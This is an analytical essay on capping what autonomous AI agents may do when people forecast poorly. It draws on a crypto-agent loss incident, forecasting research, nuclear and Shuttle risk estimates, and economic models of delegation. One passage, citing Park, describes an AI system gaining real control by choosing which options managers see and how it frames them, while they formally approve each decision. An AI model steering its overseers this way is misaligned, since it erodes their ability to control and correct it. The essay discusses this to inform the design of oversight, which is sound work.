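# Limiting the authority of autonomous systems when people cannot forecast well

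## What does it mean to limit a system's authority, and why might that offset weak forecasting?

People who deploy an autonomous system must decide beforehand what it may do, without knowing most of the situations it will face. Limiting authority is an old response to this problem. A bank clerk may have a signing limit, and a junior surgeon may have to call a senior colleague before operating. The same problem now arises with AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and take actions through software or machines with little supervision. Payments are a convenient place to study it because the harm can be measured in dollars.

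In February 2026 an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde gave away its entire holding of a cryptocurrency token. The OECD incident record *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) names the developer as Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee. In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, posted under the name pashpashpash, Pash writes that for the first several weeks the agent could read and write but could not handle money or talk to strangers. He found this "harmless but harmless is boring", so he gave the agent a wallet holding $50,000, a Twitter account and access to trading software. Strangers then created a token in the agent's name and gave it five percent of the supply. The agent began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and sending it to people who begged online.

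One morning Pash found that the agent's session had crashed because the name of a tool call exceeded a 200-character limit. Pash started a new session, and the agent rebuilt its routine from old transcripts. But the new session had no record that the agent already held a large stock of tokens, because that information was only in the lost conversation. When a stranger asked for about $320 to treat an uncle's tetanus, the agent bought roughly $300 of tokens and checked its balance only after the purchase. It mistook all 52 million tokens there for the ones it had just bought, and sent them.

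Pash put the loss at about $450,000, and the OECD record lists it as $441,000. Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* gives a paper value of about $250,000 and reports that the recipient could sell for only about $40,000 because the token had few buyers. Even the lowest of these figures is more than a hundred times what the agent meant to send. Pash mentions no ceiling on transfer size. A ceiling of $1,000 would have blocked this transfer at any of these valuations, and Pash could have set it without knowing anything about character limits.

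### Authority, capability and the terms of delegation

Authority is what a system or team may decide or do without asking. Capability is what it is able to do, with or without permission. In *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft for an industry group that develops digital identity standards, Bucci and Lu explain that the two are easier to keep separate in people than in software. An employee understands that being able to do something is not permission to do it, and is accountable for exceeding their authority. In software, somebody has to build in the limits through access controls and checks. Without them, the system's actions are limited only by its capability.

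How much authority to give a system is a separate decision from how capable a system to build or buy. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) make this point about agent design in general in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, turned it into a procedure at the oil company ExxonMobil. They score a system's capability on a five-level scale and treat that score as the upper limit on its autonomy. They then choose how much autonomy to permit, on a second five-level scale, according to risk, reversibility and who will answer for mistakes.

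Zheng and colleagues describe two systems, each given one level less authority than the software could handle. The first finds and repairs gaps in drilling sensor data. It could do the whole job alone, but a person approves the consequential steps because a badly chosen repair can corrupt other data later in the process. The second helps engineers who must review some 20,000 field reports a year. It only advises, since nobody can undo a wrong equipment size once the equipment is down a well. Zheng and colleagues do not compare accidents with and without the restrictions, so their cases are evidence that a large firm can run systems this way, but not of how much harm the restrictions prevent.

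The principal is the person or body that delegates a decision, and the delegate is the system, person or team that receives it. Pash was the principal and Lobstar Wilde the delegate. A delegate can also become a principal, as when one AI agent hands part of a job to another. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) argues that each agent should then pass on only the permissions that the smaller task needs. Otherwise a fault in a minor agent at the end of the chain could do as much damage as a fault at the top.

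A limit on authority restricts the size, rate, duration, area or kind of action a system may take. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) gives the example of an agent that may trade up to $50,000 between two set times, after which the permission lapses automatically. Consumer products are moving towards the same pattern. Under the plans in Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026), users would set spending caps, restrict which merchants an agent may pay, and choose when it must ask. The first version, described in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) in November, is stricter because every purchase needs a security check and the user's approval. OpenAI expects users to delegate within spending limits, categories or time periods later on, according to the Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026).

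A cap on spending doesn't restrict what the money is used for. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) gives the example of a company that has approved a renewal with one named supplier. An agent that accepts a cheaper quote from another supplier stays under the card's limit but exceeds its authority. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) imagines an agent that stays within a family's $5,000 holiday budget but ruins the holiday by booking nonrefundable flights on the wrong weekend. Wagman would add conditions about purpose, such as a ban on buying anything nonrefundable without asking. Such conditions can catch errors that a cap would allow, but someone has to think of them in advance.

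The last term, the safe default, is what a system does when it reaches a limit and has no instruction. For Bucci and Lu the default is refusal, so a system that cannot confirm that it may act does not act, even when the cause is only a network failure. Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, ask for more detail, including a maximum number of attempts, a deadline, and a rule for handing control back to a person. Their example is a hospital agent that coordinates patient discharges. If data are missing from a patient's chart and stay missing for two hours, the agent stops, and when it runs out of time it passes the case to the clinician on call. They note that "keep trying" is also a default, which designers often choose by not specifying another. Refusal by a payments agent usually does little harm, because an unpaid bill can wait a day, but many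 other systems have no harmless way to stop.

### Three ways to fail at forecasting

A principal may misjudge how likely a listed event is. Pash, for example, knew that a new session starts without the old conversation, but still left the agent's token holding out of the files that survive a restart.

A principal may also misjudge how much harm an event would do. Pash put $50,000 at risk, which served as a rough limit on the possible loss. The limit failed because the wallet could receive money as well as spend it, and within days it held several times that sum.

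Unforeseen events are those that nobody listed as possible, so nobody assigned them even a low probability. OpenClaw, the software that ran Lobstar Wilde, had a safeguard against lost memory. When a conversation grew too long, the software prompted the agent to save anything important before it compressed the older messages. Its designers had planned for long conversations but not for a malformed message that made the whole session unloadable, and when that happened the safeguard never ran.

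A little arithmetic separates the three. If each listed event *i* has probability *p* and would cost *h*, then

expected loss = *p*₁*h*₁ + *p*₂*h*₂ + *p*₃*h*₃ + …

Misjudging an event's likelihood or harm puts a wrong *p* or *h* into its term. An unforeseen event has no term, so the total is too low by an amount that nobody can calculate. Suppose the principal caps the harm from any single action at *c*. Every *h* larger than *c* then falls to *c*, whatever the probabilities are, even for events missing from the sum.

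A cap limits harm only if the harm has to pass through the action that the principal capped. A ceiling on payments does not stop an agent from emailing the customer list to a competitor. Still, a principal who cannot name the causes of serious harm can often name the few channels it must pass through. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a paper on access control, similarly observes that it is difficult to constrain everything agents might do, but easier to constrain which resources they can reach.

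### A payments agent with and without a cap

Suppose a company uses an agent to make 1,000 payments a month. The chance that any one payment goes wrong is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 1,000,000, but the company cannot narrow that range. One error can cost up to $1,000,000, and this example assumes the worst case, in which every error costs the full amount.

At the higher rate the company should expect one error a month, and at the lower rate one thousandth of an error. Its expected monthly loss is therefore between $1,000 and $1,000,000. A loss of $1,000 is a minor expense, but a loss of $1,000,000 might close the business. Watching the agent for a year would reveal the higher rate, which would produce about twelve errors. But the company could hardly tell a rate of 1 in 100,000 from a rate of 1 in 1,000,000, because in both cases it would most likely see no errors.

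The company now forbids the agent to pay more than $1,000 at a time without asking.

| | No cap | $1,000 cap |
|---|---|---|
| Expected errors a month | 0.001 to 1 | 0.001 to 1 |
| Largest cost of one error | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Expected monthly loss | $1,000 to $1,000,000 | $1 to $1,000 |

With the agent's authority limited, the company's highest estimate of its expected losses is now as low as its lowest estimate was before, so it can tolerate being wrong about the agent's error rate. The agent is still as error-prone as it was, and the company's uncertainty still spans a factor of a thousand. To get the same assurance from forecasting alone, the company would have had to establish that the agent errs no more than once in a million payments.

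The cap delays legitimate large payments. If 20 of the month's 1,000 payments exceed $1,000, someone has to review those 20, and some suppliers will be paid late. Companies already accept much of this delay when people make the payments. In a survey that PYMNTS cites, 57 percent of finance chiefs require two approvals or a confirming call for outgoing payments. But the delays increase quickly as the cap is lowered. At a cap of zero, a person approves every payment, and Wagman calls what remains "a faster checkout button, not an agent".

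A second, less obvious weakness is that the cap applies to each payment separately, while a single fault can affect all of them. Suppose an update scrambles the list of account numbers, and all 1,000 payments go to the wrong place at $1,000 each. The company loses $1,000,000, the same sum the cap was meant to keep it from losing.

The expected loss does not reveal this risk. Suppose each payment has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going wrong. If errors occur independently, the company loses about $1,000 in a typical month and will practically never lose a million. If errors always occur together, it loses nothing in 999 months out of 1,000 and $1,000,000 in the remaining one. The average loss is $1,000 a month in both cases. Software faults tend to follow the second pattern because the same code handles every payment. An aggregate limit, which caps the total effect of many actions, would also bound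 this loss, provided the company knows roughly what a normal month's total is.

### Three answers

The example makes limits look like a substitute for foresight, and its weaknesses make that look too simple. Three answers are in contention.

One approach is to limit a system's authority more when its errors are harder to foresee. A principal who cannot predict which errors will occur can still limit how much harm any of them could do. By the same reasoning, Arora and colleagues see a stronger case for using an agent when the team can specify, before deployment, how it will contain the harm.

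The opposite view is that people should delegate more when they cannot forecast well, because the delegate will see the situation that actually arises, while the principal has to write rules for imagined ones. The economic model of delegation depends on this difference in information. Tomašev and colleagues partly agree, arguing that in highly uncertain work people should step in as the need appears rather than at checkpoints fixed in advance.

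Setting a limit also requires foresight, because someone must choose which action to restrict, how strictly to restrict it and what the safe default should be. Bucci and Lu point out that agents built on language models work out their approach to a task as they go, so the people writing the policy may not know which permissions the task will require.

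## How well can people forecast the events that matter?

Anyone who sets a limit in advance relies on some forecast, even if only a guess at what a normal month looks like. Since the 1980s, psychologists have measured how accurate people's forecasts are, mostly on political questions. A forecaster gives a probability, such as a 90 percent chance that a president will leave office by a certain date. After that date, the researchers compare the forecast with what happened.

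The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between forecast probabilities and outcomes. An outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For a forecast of 90 percent:

the event happens: (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01

the event does not happen: (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81

A lower Brier score is better, and someone who answers 50 percent to every yes-or-no question scores 0.25. Because the score squares each error, confident mistakes raise it the most, and forecasters do best on average by giving the probability they believe. Scores also depend on how hard the questions are, so comparisons are fair only between people who answered the same ones.

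### From expert judgment to tournaments

Between 1984 and 2003 the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 28,000 predictions from 284 experts, including officials, professors and journalists. Tetlock recalls in *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment* that the experts were often only slightly more accurate than chance and usually lost to simple formulas that extended the recent past. They were also overconfident, as he describes in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*. When they were 90 percent sure that something would happen, it happened about 70 percent of the time.

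The experts in this study fell into two groups. According to Cato Unbound, one group would have lost to a chimpanzee throwing darts, while the other beat it and sometimes beat the extrapolation formulas too. Commentators often summarize the study by comparing experts to the chimpanzee, but that comparison describes only the average. The experts also had little reason to try hard. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) points out that Tetlock had promised them anonymity and held no public competition. Most people who decide what an AI agent may do are in much the same position, since nobody will score their forecasts.

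In 2011 IARPA, a research agency within the US intelligence community, began a tournament to find out how much better people could do. Five university-based groups competed, and the Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won by a wide margin. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years. More than 2,000 volunteers with at least a bachelor's degree forecast events such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. The researchers gave some volunteers, chosen at random, about 45 minutes of training in probability, and had some work in teams. Training and teamwork each improved accuracy in both years. After the first year, the researchers also placed the top 2 percent, 60 people whom they called superforecasters, in five teams of their own. These forecasters'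 scores did not slip back towards the average in the second year, as would be expected if they had merely been lucky.

The project scored both the "yes" and the "no" side of each question, which doubles the Brier score, so a constant answer of 50 percent scores 0.50. In the second year, untrained volunteers working alone averaged 0.46 in a question's first week and 0.26 in its last. Superforecasters averaged 0.25 and 0.07. The comparison is rough because people chose which questions to answer. Still, superforecasters did about as well in the first week as untrained volunteers did in the last, when much of the answer was often already in the news. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, so even the untrained volunteers went from little better than a coin toss to fairly well informed within a few months.

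Combining forecasts helped more than anything else the project tried. Its best formulas for doing this were on the right side of 50 percent in 86.2 percent of daily forecasts. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues credit these formulas with a 35 percent improvement over a plain average, compared with roughly 10 percent each for training and teamwork. Tetlock also cites a report that the project's estimates were 30 percent better than those of intelligence officers who could read classified material.

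### Forecasts over decades

Tetlock had also put longer-range questions to 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997. They estimated which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and the 1997 group estimated where borders would change. The last deadlines passed in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored the answers. These are ordinary Brier scores, from 0 to 1:

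| Question | Years ahead | Specialists | Other forecasters | Base-rate formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| | 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| | 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Border changes | 5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| | 10 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| | 25 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

A base rate is how often something happens across a group of similar cases. The formula in the last column gave every country the same probability, the frequency with which such changes actually occurred. This made it a demanding benchmark, since nobody in 1988 could have known that frequency.

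Everyone's scores got worse as they forecast further ahead, but at different rates. At 25 years, the nuclear specialists still had only half the formula's error. They had given an average probability of 72 percent to the countries that became declared nuclear powers and 9 percent to those that did not. On borders, specialist knowledge made no difference, and the forecasters' lead over the formula shrank from a third at 5 years to about an eighth at 25.

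Tetlock and his co-authors picked things that change slowly, to give the forecasters "a sporting chance". Only three countries changed their nuclear status, and the participants spent about a minute on each country. These results show that some 25-year forecasts can be good, but not how good they usually are. There is little other evidence. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains that vague wording, a problem for any forecast, is often worse in long-range ones. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* uses existing records to compare accuracy over different time spans, but finds too many confounding factors for a confident conclusion.

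The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years. The nuclear specialists put it at 5 percent on average and the others at 13 percent. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better. Tetlock and his co-authors then rescored the forecasts as if a nuclear war had broken out before 2007. The specialists would have scored 0.85 and the others 0.73, where lower is better, so a single event would have reversed the ranking.

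The Brier score does little to separate good forecasts of rare events from bad ones in general. Suppose that one in 1,000 payments made by the payments agent from the earlier example goes wrong. A forecaster who puts the chance at 1 in 1,000 will average a Brier score of 0.000999, while one who puts it at 1 in 1,000,000 will average 0.001000. The scores hardly differ, although the second forecaster has understated the danger a thousandfold. For extreme risks, Tetlock and his co-authors recommend a logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. The second forecaster does about 75 percent worse on that measure. But a principal would need many thousands of payments to detect the difference reliably, and no such series exists for a disaster that could happen only once.

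### The record on AI progress

Forecasts about AI have mostly underestimated its progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a forecasting experiment that Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023 using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. AI experts and superforecasters both expected less progress than there was. On MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, the actual result was at the far edge of what they had thought possible.

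The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, ran a larger tournament between June and October 2022. It brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast threats to humanity and related trends. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the institute published the scores in Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to four AI results that came about:

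| Result | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Technology does not always move faster than forecasters expect. The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the two groups' median forecasts were 0.32 and 0.60 million.

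Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than a sample of the educated public. But individuals in both groups did no better than two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably but still did not beat the trend formula. The institute cautions that the questions favored the formulas, because many were about unlikely events or things that change slowly.

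Forecasters have done better over a single year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, examined a survey in which 421 people made forecasts for 2025. The median forecasts were close for RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems (a forecast of 1.1 against a best result of 1.13), and for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems (40 against 40.7 percent). Respondents somewhat overestimated progress on SWE-Bench Verified, a programming test (88 against 80.9 percent), and underestimated it on simple computer tasks (60 against 72.6 percent) and cybersecurity contests (62 against 82 percent).

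The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2 percent to about 25 percent. According to Epoch AI, forecasts made before the announcement were much too low and those made afterwards were somewhat too high. The median of all the forecasts fell in between.

The same people did worse at forecasting AI's effects in the world. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. They gave a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear misuse to "high", which it did. When asked for ranges that they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the answer, they gave ranges that contained it 87 percent of the time on the programming test but only 58 percent of the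 time on revenue. The respondents came mainly through a newsletter about AI, and they underestimated revenue growth even though half of them expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030.

In October, Benjamin Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it by less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. In 2025, Todd had expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, a bolder forecast than most. It scored 94 percent by September. The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to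 have solved one in September 2026.

Todd also lists forecasts that held up. Most people expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers thought far too fast, was one of the more accurate forecasts, with events moving at 70 to 90 percent of its pace. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last. Todd guessed about halfway between the old trend and the new one, and attributes the misses in those forecasts to the new trend continuing.

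That explanation also means these misses are weaker evidence than dozens of independent failures would be. Benchmark scores, mathematical results and revenue all depend on the same models, so a forecaster who missed the acceleration would be wrong about all of them. This offers little reassurance to someone deciding how much authority to give an agent, because a principal who underestimates next year's systems will probably do so in several respects at once.

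### Predicted and actual accidents

Reactor meltdowns are too rare for a forecasting tournament, so engineers calculate their probability from the probabilities of smaller failures. They multiply the yearly rate of a fault that could start an accident by the chance that each safeguard fails. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in ten years, and each of its two backup generators fails to start one time in a hundred. The plant should lose all power once in 100,000 years. This calculation works only if the failures are independent. If a flood that comes once in 1,000 years cuts the outside power and disables both generators, the plant will lose all power about once in 1,000 years, however reliable each generator is otherwise.

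The best-known early estimate of this kind comes from the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which Norman Rasmussen directed for the US government. His team put the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per year of reactor operation. By the time of the Fukushima accident in 2011, the world's power reactors had run for a total of about 14,500 years. At Rasmussen's rate, one would expect 0.7 meltdowns. Five reactors had suffered severe core damage: one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima. That is one per 2,900 reactor-years, or about seven times the estimated rate.

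One tsunami knocked out the backup power for all three Fukushima reactors, so their accidents were not independent. Counting Fukushima once leaves three accidents. If Rasmussen's rate were right for every reactor in the world, the chance of three or more by then would have been about 4 percent.

Defenders of the method reply that Rasmussen's team studied two American plants, and that Chernobyl was a Soviet design unlike either. American power reactors have had one of the accidents listed above in more than 4,000 reactor-years. At Rasmussen's rate, the chance of at least one in 4,000 reactor-years was about 18 percent, so the American record is compatible with his estimate, but also with much higher ones.

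Defenders of these calculations also say that their purpose is to compare designs and find weak points, and that the ranking of risks matters more than the total. Rasmussen's team had some success at finding weak points. It identified small leaks and operators' mistakes as major sources of risk before the accident at Three Mile Island, where a valve stuck open and the operators made matters worse by cutting back the emergency cooling. This is a good reason for engineers to keep doing the calculations. But a principal who decides from a figure of "1 in 20,000" that a system needs no further limit is treating the total as a prediction, which its defenders say is not its purpose.

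Estimates for the Space Shuttle varied far more. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the 1986 Challenger disaster, compared NASA employees' estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight. Working engineers tended to say about 1 in 100, while managers said 1 in 100,000. Feynman noted that the managers' figure meant NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. By the time the program ended in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 missions, or about one in 68, which was close to the engineers' estimate and about 1,500 times the managers' estimate.

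Both losses came from faults that NASA already knew about. Hot gas had damaged the seals in the booster rockets on flights before Challenger, and foam had broken off the fuel tank on flights before Columbia, which was lost in 2003. NASA had grown used to these faults because the earlier crews came home. Its managers misjudged the probability of a known risk and did not use the much better estimates of the people closest to the hardware.

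### Questions that nobody asked

A forecasting tournament can score only the questions that someone thought to ask. The intelligence community chose the questions for IARPA's tournament, and each needed a deadline and a clear way to settle it. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) argues that real situations are rarely so well defined. A superforecaster's record doesn't show how often events happened that nobody had asked about, and the same is true of tournaments in which AI systems now compete against people. Tetlock thinks experts are very good at posing questions and imagining possible futures, but much weaker at putting probabilities on them.

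Asking a broader question can avoid part of this difficulty. Before Lobstar Wilde gave its tokens away, nobody was likely to ask whether an overlong tool name would crash its session. But someone could have asked whether the agent would lose more than $10,000 in its first two months. A loss from any cause would count, including causes nobody had imagined. A forecaster could start with a base rate, the share of similar agents that had lost that much. But there were few similar agents to count, because few people had yet given an agent a wallet and let strangers talk to it.

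Some forecasts are still good enough to base a limit on. A company with several years of payment records knows roughly how much it normally pays each month and can set an aggregate limit somewhat above that amount. Forecasts a few weeks or months ahead are also usable, especially the median of several people's independent forecasts. The tournament results suggest an easy precaution, which is to let a limit expire after a few months so that it never depends on a forecast much further ahead.

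We can rely much less on one confident expert, or on a guess about what AI systems will be able to do several years from now. Calculated rates for rare disasters help people decide what to repair, but the reactor and Shuttle figures show how far off the totals can be. Even good records are useful only if they cover the thing being forecast. A company's old invoices can show how large its payments usually are, but they reveal very little about how often an AI agent will send a payment to the wrong place, because human clerks made those payments.

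## Does uncertainty call for less delegation or more?

Poor forecasting can be a reason to delegate fewer decisions or more. Economists have studied this choice since the 1970s with a small mathematical model. Amador, Bagwell and Carpizo (2025), in *Generalized Delegation*, trace the model to Bengt Holmström's *On The Theory of Delegation* and list uses ranging from regulating companies to setting maximum tariffs in trade agreements. Under the standard version of the model, the principal (the party that delegates) should delegate more as uncertainty grows. Whether that advice is sound depends on what the principal is uncertain about.

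### The standard model

Suppose a hospital lets a software agent order its masks each week. The right order, *t*, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, measured in thousands of boxes. The agent can see demand on the wards, so it knows *t*, while the hospital's managers know only the range. But the agent prefers to order *b* more than *t*, perhaps because its designers penalized shortages more heavily than waste. Delegation theory calls *b* the bias, meaning the gap between what the delegate wants and what the principal wants. Here *b* is 0.1, or 100 boxes.

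The hospital's loss is the square of the error, so an order wrong by 0.2 causes four times the loss of one wrong by 0.1. Another assumption is that the principal cannot pay the delegate for good results, which is often untrue of employees but reasonable for software.

If the managers decide alone, their best choice is to order 0.5 every week, and their average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. If they leave the agent free, it orders *t* + 0.1 and the loss is always 0.1², or 0.010. The managers therefore lose about eight times as much by keeping the decision as by giving it to an agent they know is biased.

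A cap on the order does slightly better than either. Under a cap of *c*, the agent orders *t* + *b* whenever that is below *c*, and otherwise orders *c*. The average loss is

*b*²(*c* − *b*) + [*b*³ + (1 − *c*)³] / 3

The first term covers the weeks when the agent stays below the cap, and the rest covers the weeks when it reaches the cap. As *c* increases, this loss changes at the rate *b*² − (1 − *c*)², which is zero when *c* = 1 − *b*. The best cap is therefore 0.9, which reduces the loss to *b*² − 4*b*³/3, or 0.0087.

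A simpler argument also leads to a cap of 0.9. The agent reaches that cap whenever *t* is above 0.8, and in those weeks *t* averages 0.9. If the managers knew only that the agent had reached the cap, they would therefore order 0.9. Holmström proved that no other set of permitted orders does better in this case. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, give more general conditions under which the principal should permit a single unbroken range of actions, and show that these hold when the two sides' preferences are close enough. With a bias of 0.5, the best cap would be 0.5 and the agent would always order exactly that, so the managers might as well decide alone.

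Now let the right order vary more or less than it did before, with the bias still at 0.1 and the managers aware of the range:

| Range of the right order | Managers decide alone | Agent is free | Agent has the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.0033 | 0.0100 | 0.0033 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 |
| 0 to 2 | 0.3333 | 0.0100 | 0.0093 |
| 0 to 10 | 8.3333 | 0.0100 | 0.0099 |

When the right order hardly varies, the managers can set a fixed order themselves. As the right order varies more, a fixed order becomes very costly, but the agent's bias costs no more than before. The cap also loses most of its small advantage, because the agent reaches it in a smaller share of weeks.

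Political scientists call this result the uncertainty principle. A companion result, the ally principle, holds that people delegate more to those who share their aims. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) shows that both can fail when only a limited number of situations are possible. Suppose the right order is always either 0 or 1 and the agent's bias is 0.4. If the managers permit only those two orders, the agent will always choose correctly, because the right order is always closer to what it wants than the wrong one. If 0.5 also becomes a possible right order and the managers permit it, the agent will choose 0.5 in weeks when it should order nothing. A short list of permitted orders can therefore control a biased agent better than a cap does, but only if the principal can list the possible right orders in advance.

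### Evidence for the uncertainty principle

*Delegating Powers* (1999), by the political scientists David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran, tested both principles on the US Congress by comparing how much discretion major postwar laws gave to executive agencies. Congress gave agencies more discretion in complicated policy areas, where legislators were less sure of the results of their choices, and less when the other party held the presidency. Both findings fit the model. But legislators may also hand over difficult subjects to avoid blame, which would produce the first pattern even if they gave no weight to the agencies' better information.

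Evidence from pay is less direct. Data from a range of occupations suggested that employers tie pay more closely to results in uncertain lines of work. Economists had expected the opposite, because luck has more influence on results there. *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (Prendergast, 2002) argues that employers who cannot tell what their employees ought to be doing leave more of the decisions to them and reward the outcome instead. If this is correct, the employers who delegate most under uncertainty also use pay as a form of control. The hospital cannot offer its mask agent a bonus, so it cannot delegate as much as they do and expect the same results. Firms and armies that have faced an actual surprise provide a more direct test than laws or pay.

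### Asking the delegate for advice

In the model, keeping the decision and asking the agent what it sees works badly, because the managers can believe only a vague report. If the agent reported a number, the managers would subtract 0.1 to correct for its bias. The agent would expect that and inflate the number, the managers would subtract more, and so on. With a bias of 0.1, the most the agent can credibly tell them is whether *t* is above or below 0.3. They then order 0.65 if above or 0.15 if below, the averages of the two ranges. The agent has no reason to lie, since at *t* = 0.3 it wants 0.4, halfway between those orders.

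The average loss with advice is 0.031, much lower than the loss from deciding blindly but three times the loss from leaving the agent free. Free delegation beats advice in this model for any bias up to about 0.29, where *b*² reaches 1/12. The economist Wouter Dessein compared delegation with communication in 2002. According to the summary in *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026), a study of AI systems that advise managers, he concluded that delegation is efficient only when the delegate's preferences are close enough to the principal's.

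Park also draws on Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's 1997 distinction between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which is effective control over the decision. Real authority tends to go to whoever has the information and takes the initiative. Park argues that an AI system can gain it by choosing which options managers see and how it describes them, even if the managers still approve every decision. Managers who approve whatever the mask agent proposes will suffer the same loss as if they had left it free. They may also see no need for a cap, because they believe they are already limiting its authority.

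### When the principal does not know the delegate

So far the managers have known the agent's bias exactly. Suppose instead that there is a 90 percent chance that the bias is 0.1 and a 10 percent chance that it is 5, so that the agent would order 5,000 boxes too many. Leaving the agent free now gives an expected loss of

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 25 = 2.51

This is 30 times the loss from deciding alone. With a cap of 0.9, a badly biased agent orders 0.9 every week, which costs 0.243 on average. The expected loss is then

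0.9 × 0.0087 + 0.1 × 0.243 = 0.032

The managers could reduce this to 0.025 by lowering the cap to about 0.75. With either cap, an agent that may be badly biased still serves them better than a fixed order of 0.5.

The managers also don't need to know how bad the bias might be. If it were 50 instead of 5, the expected loss from free delegation would rise to about 250, but the loss under the cap would stay at 0.032. They do need to know the bias's direction. If the badly biased agent wanted to order 5 too few, and the software accepted negative orders as returns to the supplier, a cap would not stop it, and the managers would need a floor as well.

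A delegate may also respond to a limit by doing something else the principal dislikes. An agent that cannot order more than 900 boxes of masks at a time might place two orders or buy a more expensive kind. *Robust Delegation* (Alonso, Gan and Hu, 2025) studies a principal who knows what the delegate would do without limits, but not what it would do instead if a limit ruled that out. The principal judges each limit by the worst substitute the delegate might choose.

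In one of their examples, the decision has two dimensions, like a point on a round map. The principal always wants to go in the same direction from the center as the delegate, but only a fraction of the distance. If the principal knows how the delegate ranks all the alternatives, the best limit is a smaller circle. If not, partial limits lose their value, and the principal should allow complete freedom when the fraction is above one half and none when it is below. Uncertainty about the delegate's preferences can therefore be a reason to give it more authority as well as less. For a decision on a single scale, such as the size of an order, Alonso and colleagues find that the best rule is still an ordinary range. A cap therefore gives the clearest protection when the delegate cannot get around it by changing something else.

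### When the principal does not know the world

The cap of 0.9 depends on the managers' belief that the right order never exceeds 1. If it actually ranges from 0 to 2, the average loss under the cap is 0.226, compared with 0.010 for a free agent. The opposite mistake adds little loss. If the managers expect a range of 0 to 2 and set the cap at 1.9, but the right order never exceeds 1, the agent never reaches the cap and the average loss is 0.010, compared with 0.0087 under a cap of 0.9. With a mildly biased delegate, a principal who is unsure of the range should set the cap too high rather than too low.

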